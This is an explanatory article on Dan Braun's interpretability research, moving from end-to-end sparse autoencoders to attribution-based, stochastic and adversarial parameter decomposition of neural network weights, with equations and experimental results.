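# Dan Braun's shift from activation-space to parameter-space interpretability

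## Braun's work on sparse autoencoders, 2022 to May 2024

Dan Braun is an interpretability researcher who studies the internals of neural networks to work out what they compute. From 2022 to 2024, much of his published work concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break the numbers a network computes as it runs (its activations) into simpler pieces. In January 2025, he and his colleagues began publishing methods that break up the network's weights instead.

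Braun came to the subject as a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In May 2023 he helped found Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, and co-signed its launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research*, by Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues. In a hiring post that August, Apollo said that Braun, its Lead Engineer, and the researcher Lucius Bushnaq led its interpretability work, with advice from Lee Sharkey. Braun has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, where he is a Member of Technical Staff, according to The Org.

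### Activations, parameters and superposition

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a layer does this. Training sets them, and afterward they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with the input. In GPT2-small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the main channel between layers (the "residual stream") carries 768 activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

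Most of those 768 numbers don't stand for one recognisable property of the text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties, or "features", than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but this seldom happens between features that rarely occur together.

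This makes the network hard to interpret. A single activation means little by itself, and standard methods for finding important directions return no more directions than there are dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a simple network that researchers train on another network's activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *a* into a long list of mostly zero entries *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

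$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = D^{\top} z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of *D* is a direction in activation space, and *D* as a whole is the dictionary. An entry in the dictionary is a latent, and it is active when its number in *z* is above zero. The dictionary has many more latents than the activations have dimensions, so it has room for features in superposition. The usual training loss has two terms:

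$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the active latents, which encourages the SAE to use few of them at a time, and φ sets the strength of this penalty. Ideally, each latent matches one feature after training.

In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a Conjecture interim report that was one of the first to report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could recover features from superposition. They built artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained SAEs on them. The team was slightly surprised that the decoder recovered the true directions, and it still recovered nearly all of them with dictionaries up to eight times larger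 than necessary. The results on a small six-layer language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different latents, which should not happen if they are finding the same underlying features. The team listed possible causes, including that the dictionaries were too small and that real language data may have no consistent "true" features to find.

In a later retrospective on that report, Sharkey was pleased with its influence but thought SAEs "probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features". He still expected the method to remain central, and he and his collaborators began trying to fix it.

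### The complaint about reconstruction

Braun, Jordan Taylor and colleagues published the fix in May 2024 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Sharkey had the original idea and designed most of the experiments. Braun led the analysis and software development with Taylor and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill.

Reconstruction error weights each part of the activations by its size, but a large component may have almost no effect on the next layers, while a small one may determine the output. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations is therefore rewarded for describing patterns in the data whether or not the network uses them. This would be harmless if the activations came from a short, fixed list of true features, because the SAE would find them all. In practice, larger dictionaries keep producing narrower latents (researchers call this feature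 splitting), and in the limit could give every data point its own latent. A limited dictionary can then fill up with distinctions that don't matter to the network.

The paper's most convincing evidence that standard SAEs waste latents is a single example from layer 10 of GPT2-small. Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 latents in a standard SAE that had no common meaning but all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. An SAE trained by the team's new method had 2 latents in the same region. To test whether the direction mattered, the team replaced each activation's component along it with the value from a different text, at every position but the first. The model's output hardly changed, and it changed less than when they did the same to any of the next 29 directions. The standard SAE had therefore used hundreds of latents on a direction that barely affects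 the model's output. The example shows that this waste happens, but the cluster is under 2% of the roughly 33,000 latents in use in that SAE, and how much of the rest is wasted remains open.

Other groups have since raised related concerns. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argued that standard SAEs tend to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output, and they used gradients in training to correct this. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported a more troubling result. SAE quality scores were broadly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights. A random model has learned no algorithm, so a good score on those measures cannot show that the latents belong to a learned algorithm.

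### Three ways to train the same autoencoder

Braun and colleagues kept the architecture and changed what the SAE has to get right. The standard version, which they call local, uses the loss above. For the end-to-end version they insert the SAE's output into the model in place of the original activations, run the remaining layers, and compare the model's predictions for the next token with and without the insertion:

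$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here *y* is the model's original probability distribution over next tokens, *ŷ* is the distribution with the SAE in place, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activations. Training updates only the SAE's parameters and leaves the model's frozen.

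The team saw a risk in this. An SAE could reach the right output by a route that the model never takes, for instance by exploiting some transformation in a later layer that normally serves another purpose. Their third version therefore also penalises differences in the activations of the later layers:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

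The SAE is at layer *l* of *L*, and β sets the weight of the extra term. "Ds" is short for downstream. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can drop whatever the later layers do not use.

### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used GPT2-small. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10, using 400,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The team repeated the main comparison on Tinystories-1M, a model with a million parameters that writes simple children's stories, and found the same pattern.

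To compare the three types fairly, Braun and colleagues picked SAEs that raise the model's cross-entropy loss by about the same amount. Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and GPT2-small's was 3.139 without any SAE. A latent counts as live if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Layer | SAE type | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in loss |
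|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end + downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

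The local SAEs needed roughly twice as many active latents or more for similar performance. Performance matched less closely at layer 10, where the downstream version did worse than the local one, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in active latents. At layer 6, with equal numbers of active latents, both new types caused less than 45% of the loss increase that the local type did. Neither a dictionary two-thirds larger nor twice the training data noticeably improved the local SAEs.

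The totals in the fourth column are weaker evidence because they partly depend on training settings. The team found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of live latents in any type of SAE, with little harm up to a point. The effect seemed stronger for the two new types, which suggests that better tuning would widen the gap.

As the team had feared, the plain end-to-end SAE produced activations far from the original ones in every later layer. Part of the difference was scale. At layer 6 its output had about 31% of the proper length, against 92% for the local SAE, but the model can tolerate this because it rescales its activations before using them. Correcting for scale reduced the distance a lot but left the ranking unchanged. The downstream version stayed about as close to the original activations in later layers as the local SAE did, and kept nearly all of the efficiency gain.

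SAEs trained with different random seeds showed the same split. A seed determines an SAE's starting weights and its training data, and two SAEs that differ only in their seed should learn the same features if those features are really there. At layer 6, local SAEs from two seeds learned similar directions, and so did downstream ones, but plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. The paper's most important negative result is probably that matching the output does not identify the dictionary the model uses, since many dictionaries evidently give the right output.

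Even the agreement between local SAEs may depend on how long they are trained. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small arithmetic model. Reconstruction error leveled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

To measure interpretability, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation of each latent from the five examples that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 other strong examples, and the team scored the latent by the accuracy of those predictions. When the downstream and local SAEs were matched for the number of active latents, they scored the same at all three layers. When they were matched for performance, the downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and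 the same at layer 10. By this measure, which the team called imperfect, the new method did not make latents less interpretable. The measure covers only text that activates a latent strongly, and Braun told a reader of the team's LessWrong post that they had scored only 200 random latents per dictionary.

### Weaknesses, and Braun's replies to readers

The team trained SAEs to preserve the model's output and then graded them on how well they preserved it. Braun and colleagues raised this as a problem themselves, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answered that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so optimising for that directly is right. The answer is fair, but the seed result shows its limit, since the plain end-to-end SAE scored very well on the target and was the least trustworthy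 of the three as a description of the model.

For the NeurIPS version of the paper, Braun and colleagues also tested the SAEs on a task they were not trained for, checking whether GPT2-small still matched verbs to subjects with an SAE in place, in sentences such as "The secretary near the cars has". A score of 100% means that the SAE leaves the model's preference for the correct verb unchanged. On that type of sentence, the local SAE scored 96% at layer 6 and the downstream SAE 79%, but at layer 10 the local SAE scored 79% and the downstream SAE 107%. The team found no clear pattern across layers and sentence types and called the results inconclusive. If the new latents are the ones that matter to the model, one would hope to see an effect on a task as basic as grammar, but the team suspected that single tasks may be too noisy to show it.

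The drawback Braun and his coauthors stressed most was training time. At layer 6, training took 4 hours 45 minutes for a local SAE and about 11 hours 20 minutes for either of the other two types. Slower training was the only downside Braun listed in his conference slides. He and his coauthors also noted that the results needed testing on more sizes and types of model.

A LessWrong reader asked why the plain end-to-end SAEs did worse than the downstream ones at some layers, given that they have fewer constraints. Braun said the intermediate losses might help training a little, but that he "wouldn't be surprised if better hyperparams eliminated this difference". He added that the team had put more effort into tuning the local SAEs than the new ones. That makes the main comparison more believable, since the baseline had the advantage.

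Another reader hoped that the seed problem was superficial, and that perhaps the decoder directions differed between seeds while the latents still activated on the same tokens. Braun did not find this intuitive and asked for the reasoning. The reader then checked which tokens activated which latents, found much less overlap for the end-to-end SAEs, and concluded in the same thread that the paper's claim was "substantiated".

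On training time, Braun replied that speed had not been the aim and that he expected big gains from mixing local and end-to-end training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) showed that he was right to expect this. Adding a short final phase of training on output and reconstruction together to an ordinary local SAE gave slightly larger gains than full end-to-end training.

### What the method left alone

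An end-to-end SAE produces a list of directions in the activations at one point in the network, even if training it takes less compute. Braun and colleagues used the later layers to decide which directions to include, but they treated those layers as a fixed function from activations to predictions. At layer 6, for example, they found latents that activate on the word "by" in a broad range of contexts. The dictionary gives the direction and the words that trigger it, but it does not show which weights in the earlier layers detect the word or what the weights in the later layers do with the result.

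## Why the team turned from activations to parameters, May 2024 to January 2025

### A search for sparse interactions

Apollo's interpretability team was already working on how the directions found at one layer affect those at the next. In the same month as the end-to-end paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) described a method that looks for directions with few connections to the next layer. Bushnaq led the theory. Braun led the development of the code, which he and Goldowsky-Dill got running on language models.

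Unlike SAEs, the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions; the features just don't line up with individual neurons. The team knew of the evidence for superposition but wanted to test this simpler possibility.

The first step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. The method drops directions that hardly vary and rescales the rest to equal variance. Then it works backward from the last layer. For every input *x* it computes

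$$J^{\,l}_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,l+1}_i}{\partial f^{\,l}_j}(x)$$

which is how much feature *i* at the next layer changes when direction *j* at this layer changes. A singular value decomposition of all these numbers gives a new set of directions, ranked by their influence on the next layer. The method discards any with no influence, however much they vary. The team hoped that the remaining ones would interact sparsely, though it had no proof that they always would. To check, it deleted connections between layers, weakest first, and counted how many the network needed to keep performing well.

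The method did best on five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At every layer, these networks needed fewer connections with the new directions than with PCA's. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, where PCA spread it over several. When the team set that direction to its average value for the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses it to distinguish animals from vehicles.

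Results were mixed on networks that add two numbers modulo 113. Compared with PCA's directions, fewer of the new ones had no effect on the output, and they always needed fewer connections across the attention layer. Across the other main layer, they needed fewer connections in only three of the five networks, and they were no easier to interpret.

On GPT2-small, the new directions gave no real gain. With either set of directions, the team could delete 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1. The new directions did slightly better, but the results were noisy. The team could interpret the first four, which all track position in the text, but made little sense of the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that their assumption was wrong for language models, and they thought SAE latents were easier to interpret. The team was left with one method that could handle superposition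 but ignored connections, and another that accounted for connections but couldn't handle superposition.

### Braun's worry about "cashing in"

By August 2024 Braun was saying publicly that the field needed new ideas. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had written an essay against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand, so a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith accepted that networks represent some things as directions, but he doubted that they represent everything this way and thought that a lot of research relied on the unstated assumption that they do.

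Braun agreed in a comment. He worried that researchers were trying to "cash in" too early on methods they knew might have significant flaws. He was glad that many people were pushing those methods to see where they failed, but he thought too few were looking for "new fundamental theories or methods". He didn't think the problem was as hard as those in physics or mathematics. He wanted big labs to start more varied teams and funders to support work outside the mainstream.

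The comment doesn't mention a particular flaw or parameters. In a later comment about AI security, Braun said he was excited about an interpretability agenda his team had started. He didn't say which, but it was probably parameter decomposition.

The team's detailed objections came in January 2025. On 8 January Apollo published the post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, on which Braun gave feedback. On 25 January Apollo announced *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which proposed decomposing a network's weights into mechanisms, the separate jobs that make up its algorithm. Sharkey, the paper's last author, told Filan in a June 2025 podcast episode, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that the paper brought together his own dissatisfaction with SAEs and Bushnaq's ideas about a foundation for decomposing networks.

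### Feature splitting and the "red square"

SAE training doesn't encourage sparse connections between latents in neighbouring layers, and Braun and colleagues argued that feature splitting makes this worse. When one latent for dogs splits into separate latents for greyhounds, terriers and other breeds, each new latent has its own connections to the next layer, even if the layer's computation is very simple. Their example was a layer that applies a single linear map to its input. A sparse dictionary can describe that one map with more and more latents, each more specific, even though the layer hasn't changed. They expected parameter decomposition to avoid this because its parts must add up to the network's weights.

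The sparsity penalty itself can favour the wrong latents. As an illustration, suppose that an activation vector is the sum of two features, "red" and "square", with directions *r* and *s* that are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE can rebuild it with two latents, each with an activation of 1. It can also use a single "red square" latent that points halfway between them:

$$r + s \;=\; 1\cdot r + 1\cdot s \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{r+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

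An SAE can reconstruct a red square exactly with either two latents, "red" and "square", or one combined "red square" latent. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activations, which is 2 for the two latents and √2 (about 1.41) for the combined one. The combined latent therefore gives a lower loss, even if the rest of the network handles colour and shape separately. End-to-end training doesn't change this, because both options give later layers the same input and only the penalty differs.

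The example simplifies one in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which has red and blue squares and circles. With four latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, describing an object takes only one active latent, while separate latents for colour and shape need two. The post's authors told a reader that combined latents aren't always sparser. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, there are nine combinations but only six separate features. They claimed that an SAE trained on one layer will learn whichever version is sparser, and that the activations alone cannot show which version the network uses.

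One reader thought this mattered less than the title suggested. Every red thing in the example is a red square or a red circle, so adding the effects of those two latents gives the effect of "red". The post's authors replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information. They wrote that working out the network's own features from what it does downstream "is the whole job of a decomposition". The reader answered that knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a big achievement, even without knowing exactly how it organises them.

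Both have a point, and the disagreement is mostly about what interpretability is for. Combined latents may be good enough for telling whether a model is representing "red", but they are a poor guide to the model's algorithm. Their number also grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 separate features.

Researchers outside this exchange also disagree about whether splitting is a problem, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. Several of Braun's Apollo colleagues worked on that review with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, but Braun is not an author. Newer SAE designs reduce splitting. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train a small dictionary together with larger ones that contain it, which encourages the small one to keep the broad features. Such designs weaken splitting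 as a practical objection to SAEs, but they don't show which level of detail the network itself uses.

### What a list of latents leaves out

In the June 2024 Apollo Research post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel argued that even a perfect SAE would leave a lot unexplained. Mendel co-authored both the Local Interaction Basis paper and the January paper. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, in order, and two-dimensional maps of SAE directions show rich patterns where one would otherwise expect a random mess. Superposition alone doesn't explain this structure, because under it the direction of each feature wouldn't much matter as long as features that occur together didn't interfere. Mendel considered the reply that an SAE's matrix of directions already records the structure, but said the matrix was no more an explanation than the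 network's own weight matrices would be, since nobody understands what is in it.

He also had an explanation for why SAEs might work well even if latents aren't the right units. In a space where the distance between two sentences matches the difference in their meaning, sentences about blue things will form a cluster, and so will sentences about boats, with sentences about blue boats close to both. A method that looks for clusters will find these, and they will make sense to people, but they are a by-product of organising the space by distance. To the extent that training an SAE resembles clustering, interpretable latents are weak evidence that the network computes with them. Mendel thought toy models with a known answer were an underrated way to find a better theory, and the team later tested its first parameter method on models of that kind.

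Braun and colleagues suggested that the structure might come from the network's mechanisms. Other researchers had found an SAE latent for Einstein whose direction was similar to those of latents for physics, German things and famous people. Braun's team proposed that the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything with a component in the physics direction, so the Einstein direction has to include one. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments couldn't test it because they were all on toy models.

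The circle of weekdays raises another difficulty, because a latent has only one number and a position on a circle takes two. An SAE can only cover a curved shape with many latents, each active on a short stretch. In an example from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an SAE cuts a curve into 500 such pieces, while the network uses 100 directions, placed more densely where its later computations need precision. Few of the SAE's pieces would match any of the network's directions. According to the article, SAEs trained on GPT2-small do find a set of latents like this for a token's position in the text. In its January announcement, Apollo Research listed multi-dimensional features among the problems that parameter decomposition might deal with, but the paper itself left this for future work. Braun's colleagues at Goodfire were still using SAEs to study curved geometry in 2026.

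### Mechanisms spread over several layers

An SAE decomposes activations from one place in the network, but a mechanism may span several. Braun and colleagues gave the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible could be spread across many neurons in several layers, so a dictionary for any one layer would capture only part of the process. A mechanism can also be split across several attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The team argued that researchers would have to adapt sparse dictionaries to each case, whereas a single vector in parameter space can include weights from anywhere in the network.

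Crosscoders, a variant of SAEs, partly address this because they take in and reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. The team accepted that crosscoders can find representations that span layers, but objected that they still decompose activations, which are what the mechanisms produce. The team also admitted that its own first method could rate a computation as more complex merely because the network had spread it over two layers.

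### Results and computations

The most basic objection, which end-to-end training did not resolve, is that a dictionary does not explain how the weights compute anything. Sharkey and colleagues listed this among the limits of sparse dictionary learning, and Sharkey told Filan that the parameter approach concentrates "more on the computations, rather than the results of the computations".

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of ten neurons that together approximate the function *x*². The next weights read the answer from only one direction among the ten activations, and the other nine are by-products. An SAE or PCA on those activations will probably miss that direction, because only the weights distinguish it from the others. Anyone can look up the direction in a case this small, but nobody can in a layer that computes 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons,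 because the groups of neurons overlap. The by-products might even look meaningful, since they become active on related inputs.

Supporters of activation-based methods can reply that researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it and watching the output. The post acknowledged that this gives some signal, but expressed doubt that it could distinguish the network's own feature from a nearby direction.

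Transcoders are a better reply. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input, so its latents describe what the layer does as well as what it contains. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to its answer. Activation-based work can therefore follow a computation, at least in part. The January post called transcoders "directionally correct".

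They agreed with a reader, though, that the standard versions have some of the same problems as SAEs. The reader described data that lie on a complicated curve and a layer that rotates them. The rotation doesn't depend on the curve, but a transcoder would still cut the curve into pieces and learn how to rotate each one.

Braun and colleagues added that a transcoder's functions differ in form from the network's own. A standard transcoder sums latents that switch on above a threshold, while the layer it replaces may use the smooth GELU function, as GPT2-small's neurons do, or the softmax in attention. The team argued that some error will therefore remain however many latents the transcoder has. Parameter decomposition keeps the network's own functions and splits up only the weights that feed them.

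How much this difference in form matters is an empirical question. A close approximation could still be a good guide to the steps a layer takes, or it could reach the right output by different steps, as the plain end-to-end SAE did. The January paper included no measured comparison with transcoders, and the team first published one in 2026, with its third method.

Most researchers had started with activations for good reasons. One reader of the January post pointed out that weights alone can't show whether a model is safe. A classifier that separates A from B might be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, which its weights don't show. The team's method does use data, running inputs through the network to see which parts are needed for each one, but people still have to work out what those parts are about. Networks also have far more weights than activations. GPT2-small has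 about 85 million weights.

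## Three methods for decomposing parameters, and what they found, January 2025 to 2026

The weights of a network form one long list of numbers, which is also a single vector, θ, in a space with one dimension per weight. Braun and colleagues proposed splitting this vector into a sum of "parameter components", each as long as θ and each ideally holding one mechanism:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

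Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the network's parameters, so the team added two conditions. A few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Without the second condition, the whole network could count as one component.

The hard part is finding out which components the network needs for a given input. The direct test is ablation, switching components off and checking whether the output changes. But even 20 components can be switched on and off in more than a million combinations, and a language model probably has thousands of mechanisms. The team has published three methods, which differ mainly in how they avoid testing every combination.

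### APD: scoring components by their gradients

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from January 2025, estimates each component's importance from gradients instead of by ablation. It runs the network on an input, computes how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight, and uses these gradients to score each component. It then adds up the *k* highest-scoring components, runs the same input through a network with only those weights, and trains the components to make the second output match the first.

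APD has three losses:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad L_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta),\, f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big), \qquad L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. In the second, κ(*x*) is the sum of the top *k* components and *D* measures the difference between the two outputs. The third adds up the singular values λ of each active component's matrices, with *p* below 1, which favours components that use few directions and few layers. In some experiments the team also matched some hidden activations, a safeguard similar to the one it had added to end-to-end SAEs.

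The team tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. The first was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions. The second computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the third spread 100 functions over two layers of 25 neurons each. Braun and colleagues reported that APD recovered the known mechanisms in all three, up to a small error. It could put a function's weights from both layers into one component, but some components also contained a little of another function's mechanism.

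Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that APD had found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. The value of *k* was especially hard to choose, because researchers who build a toy model know roughly how many mechanisms each input uses, but nobody knows this for a language model. APD also needs a lot of memory, since every component is as large as the network. A thousand components for GPT2-small would take about 85 billion numbers. Gradients can also be poor predictors of what ablation does, because they describe the effect of a small change and ablation is a large one.

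### SPD: ablating at random

The June 2025 paper replaced APD with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD). Bushnaq and Braun did most of the work while still at Apollo. SPD breaks each weight matrix into "subcomponents", which are matrices of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction *v* is in the incoming activations and adds that amount of the direction *u* to the output. Each subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to describe, instead of the 589,824 in a full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

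SPD also drops the gradient scores and *k*. For each subcomponent, a small network learns to predict its causal importance *g* on the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength between off and on. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance scores so that the output stays the same whatever the random numbers are. A penalty on *g* pushes the scores toward zero, since otherwise SPD could call everything essential and never ablate anything. The full loss is

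$$L_{\text{SPD}} = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random, one matrix}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

where the two middle terms measure the change in output when SPD masks all the matrices at once or only one at a time.

This is a better definition of "in use" than APD's. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both doesn't change the model's output, but removing just one does. A test that only removes them together would therefore wrongly classify them as unused. SPD also uses partial and uneven ablations, so it would classify both as important.

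Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models. SPD also succeeded on two harder models on which APD worked poorly, a superposition model with an extra matrix in the middle and a deeper version of the model that spreads functions over layers. It was less sensitive to its settings and avoided APD's tendency to shrink the weights it learned. But each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so the researchers still had to group subcomponents into mechanisms, which was easy only because they already knew what the mechanisms were.

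*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted SPD to transformers, the type of network behind language models. It identified induction heads in a toy transformer, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and also applied SPD to one layer of GPT2-small. It added a training loss computed with every mask set exactly to its causal importance. Braun's team later warned that a decomposition can score almost perfectly on that measure without capturing any more of the network's computation.

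### VPD: searching for the worst ablation

When the team tried SPD on language models, random ablation was too weak a test. A good decomposition should survive every combination of ablations, but random sampling mostly tests typical ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which keeps the random ablations and adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ones. The optimiser can weaken only what the causal importance scores mark as unneeded.

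A small example shows why this discourages splitting. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional input, so (1, 0) gives (1, 0). Two pieces, one for each axis, are enough to describe it. A decomposition could instead use four pieces of the form *uu*ᵀ, where *u* is a unit vector at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. These add up to twice the original mechanism, so a remainder term subtracts the excess.

If inputs only ever point in those four directions, the split looks better than the honest answer, because one piece is always enough. With two pieces, a diagonal input needs both. On the input (1, 0), the 0-degree piece alone gives the right output. But the 45-degree piece is supposed to be irrelevant here, so switching it on should change nothing:

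$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is wrong, so the split fails the test. The two honest pieces pass, since the 90-degree piece adds nothing to (1, 0).

Random ablation would also reveal this split, but through a smaller error. If the three pieces and the remainder that aren't needed for (1, 0) are each switched on at a random strength, their errors partly cancel, so the output is right on average but typically off by about 0.4. An optimiser can switch on all the pieces and leave out the remainder, which doubles the output to (2, 0), an error of 1. In a decomposition with thousands of pieces, random errors have many more chances to cancel.

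However, an optimiser with complete freedom would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out. The optimiser could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction and ruin the output of a good decomposition. When evaluating VPD, the team therefore makes the optimiser use the same settings for a whole batch of texts, so it can only exploit flaws that show up on many inputs.

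VPD's other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often. The team had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along their reading direction or against it. The earlier losses did not favor separating these jobs, but the new penalty does, because it penalizes one subcomponent that is important half of the time more than two that are each important a quarter of the time. The complete loss has five terms: random ablation, adversarial ablation, causal importance, frequency, and the size of the remainder.

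The paper's contributions statement credits Bushnaq with the adversarial loss and most of the work on the frequency penalty. Oliver Clive-Griffin, a colleague at Goodfire, had the idea of carrying the optimiser's settings over from one training step to the next, and Braun had the idea of improving them several times within each step. Braun was responsible for training the language model that the team decomposed, tuned settings throughout the project, and shared management of the code equally with Clive-Griffin. Sharkey planned the paper and managed the project. Braun's listed contribution to the writing was editing, so the paper's arguments are best read as the team's.

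### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. VPD used 9,972, and on average about 205 were causally important at each token.

The number of pieces in use stayed about the same when the team gave VPD room for half, twice or four times as many. The transcoders the team trained for comparison used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is the best evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting in a real language model. It doesn't prove that the 9,972 pieces are the right ones, since a method could produce a stable number of wrong pieces.

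Many of the pieces are interpretable. The team's clearest results come from the second layer's attention, which works by matching a "query" from one token with "keys" from earlier ones. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, direct attention to the most recent tokens. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. A more specialized pair detects phrases such as "it is", mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another. Studying attention one head at a time, as researchers usually do, would reveal only part of the first mechanism.

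The team also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". Without adversarial ablation, they found six subcomponents that seemed to explain the prediction. One group carried forward the femaleness of "princess", and another responded to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, which should have been a warning sign because the original model gave it only 0.586. When the optimiser partly switched other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six had left out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. Including adversarial ablation in the search produced a graph of 150 subcomponents, though the probability still fell to 0.443 under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much earlier work on circuits has the same problem, which this example makes plausible.

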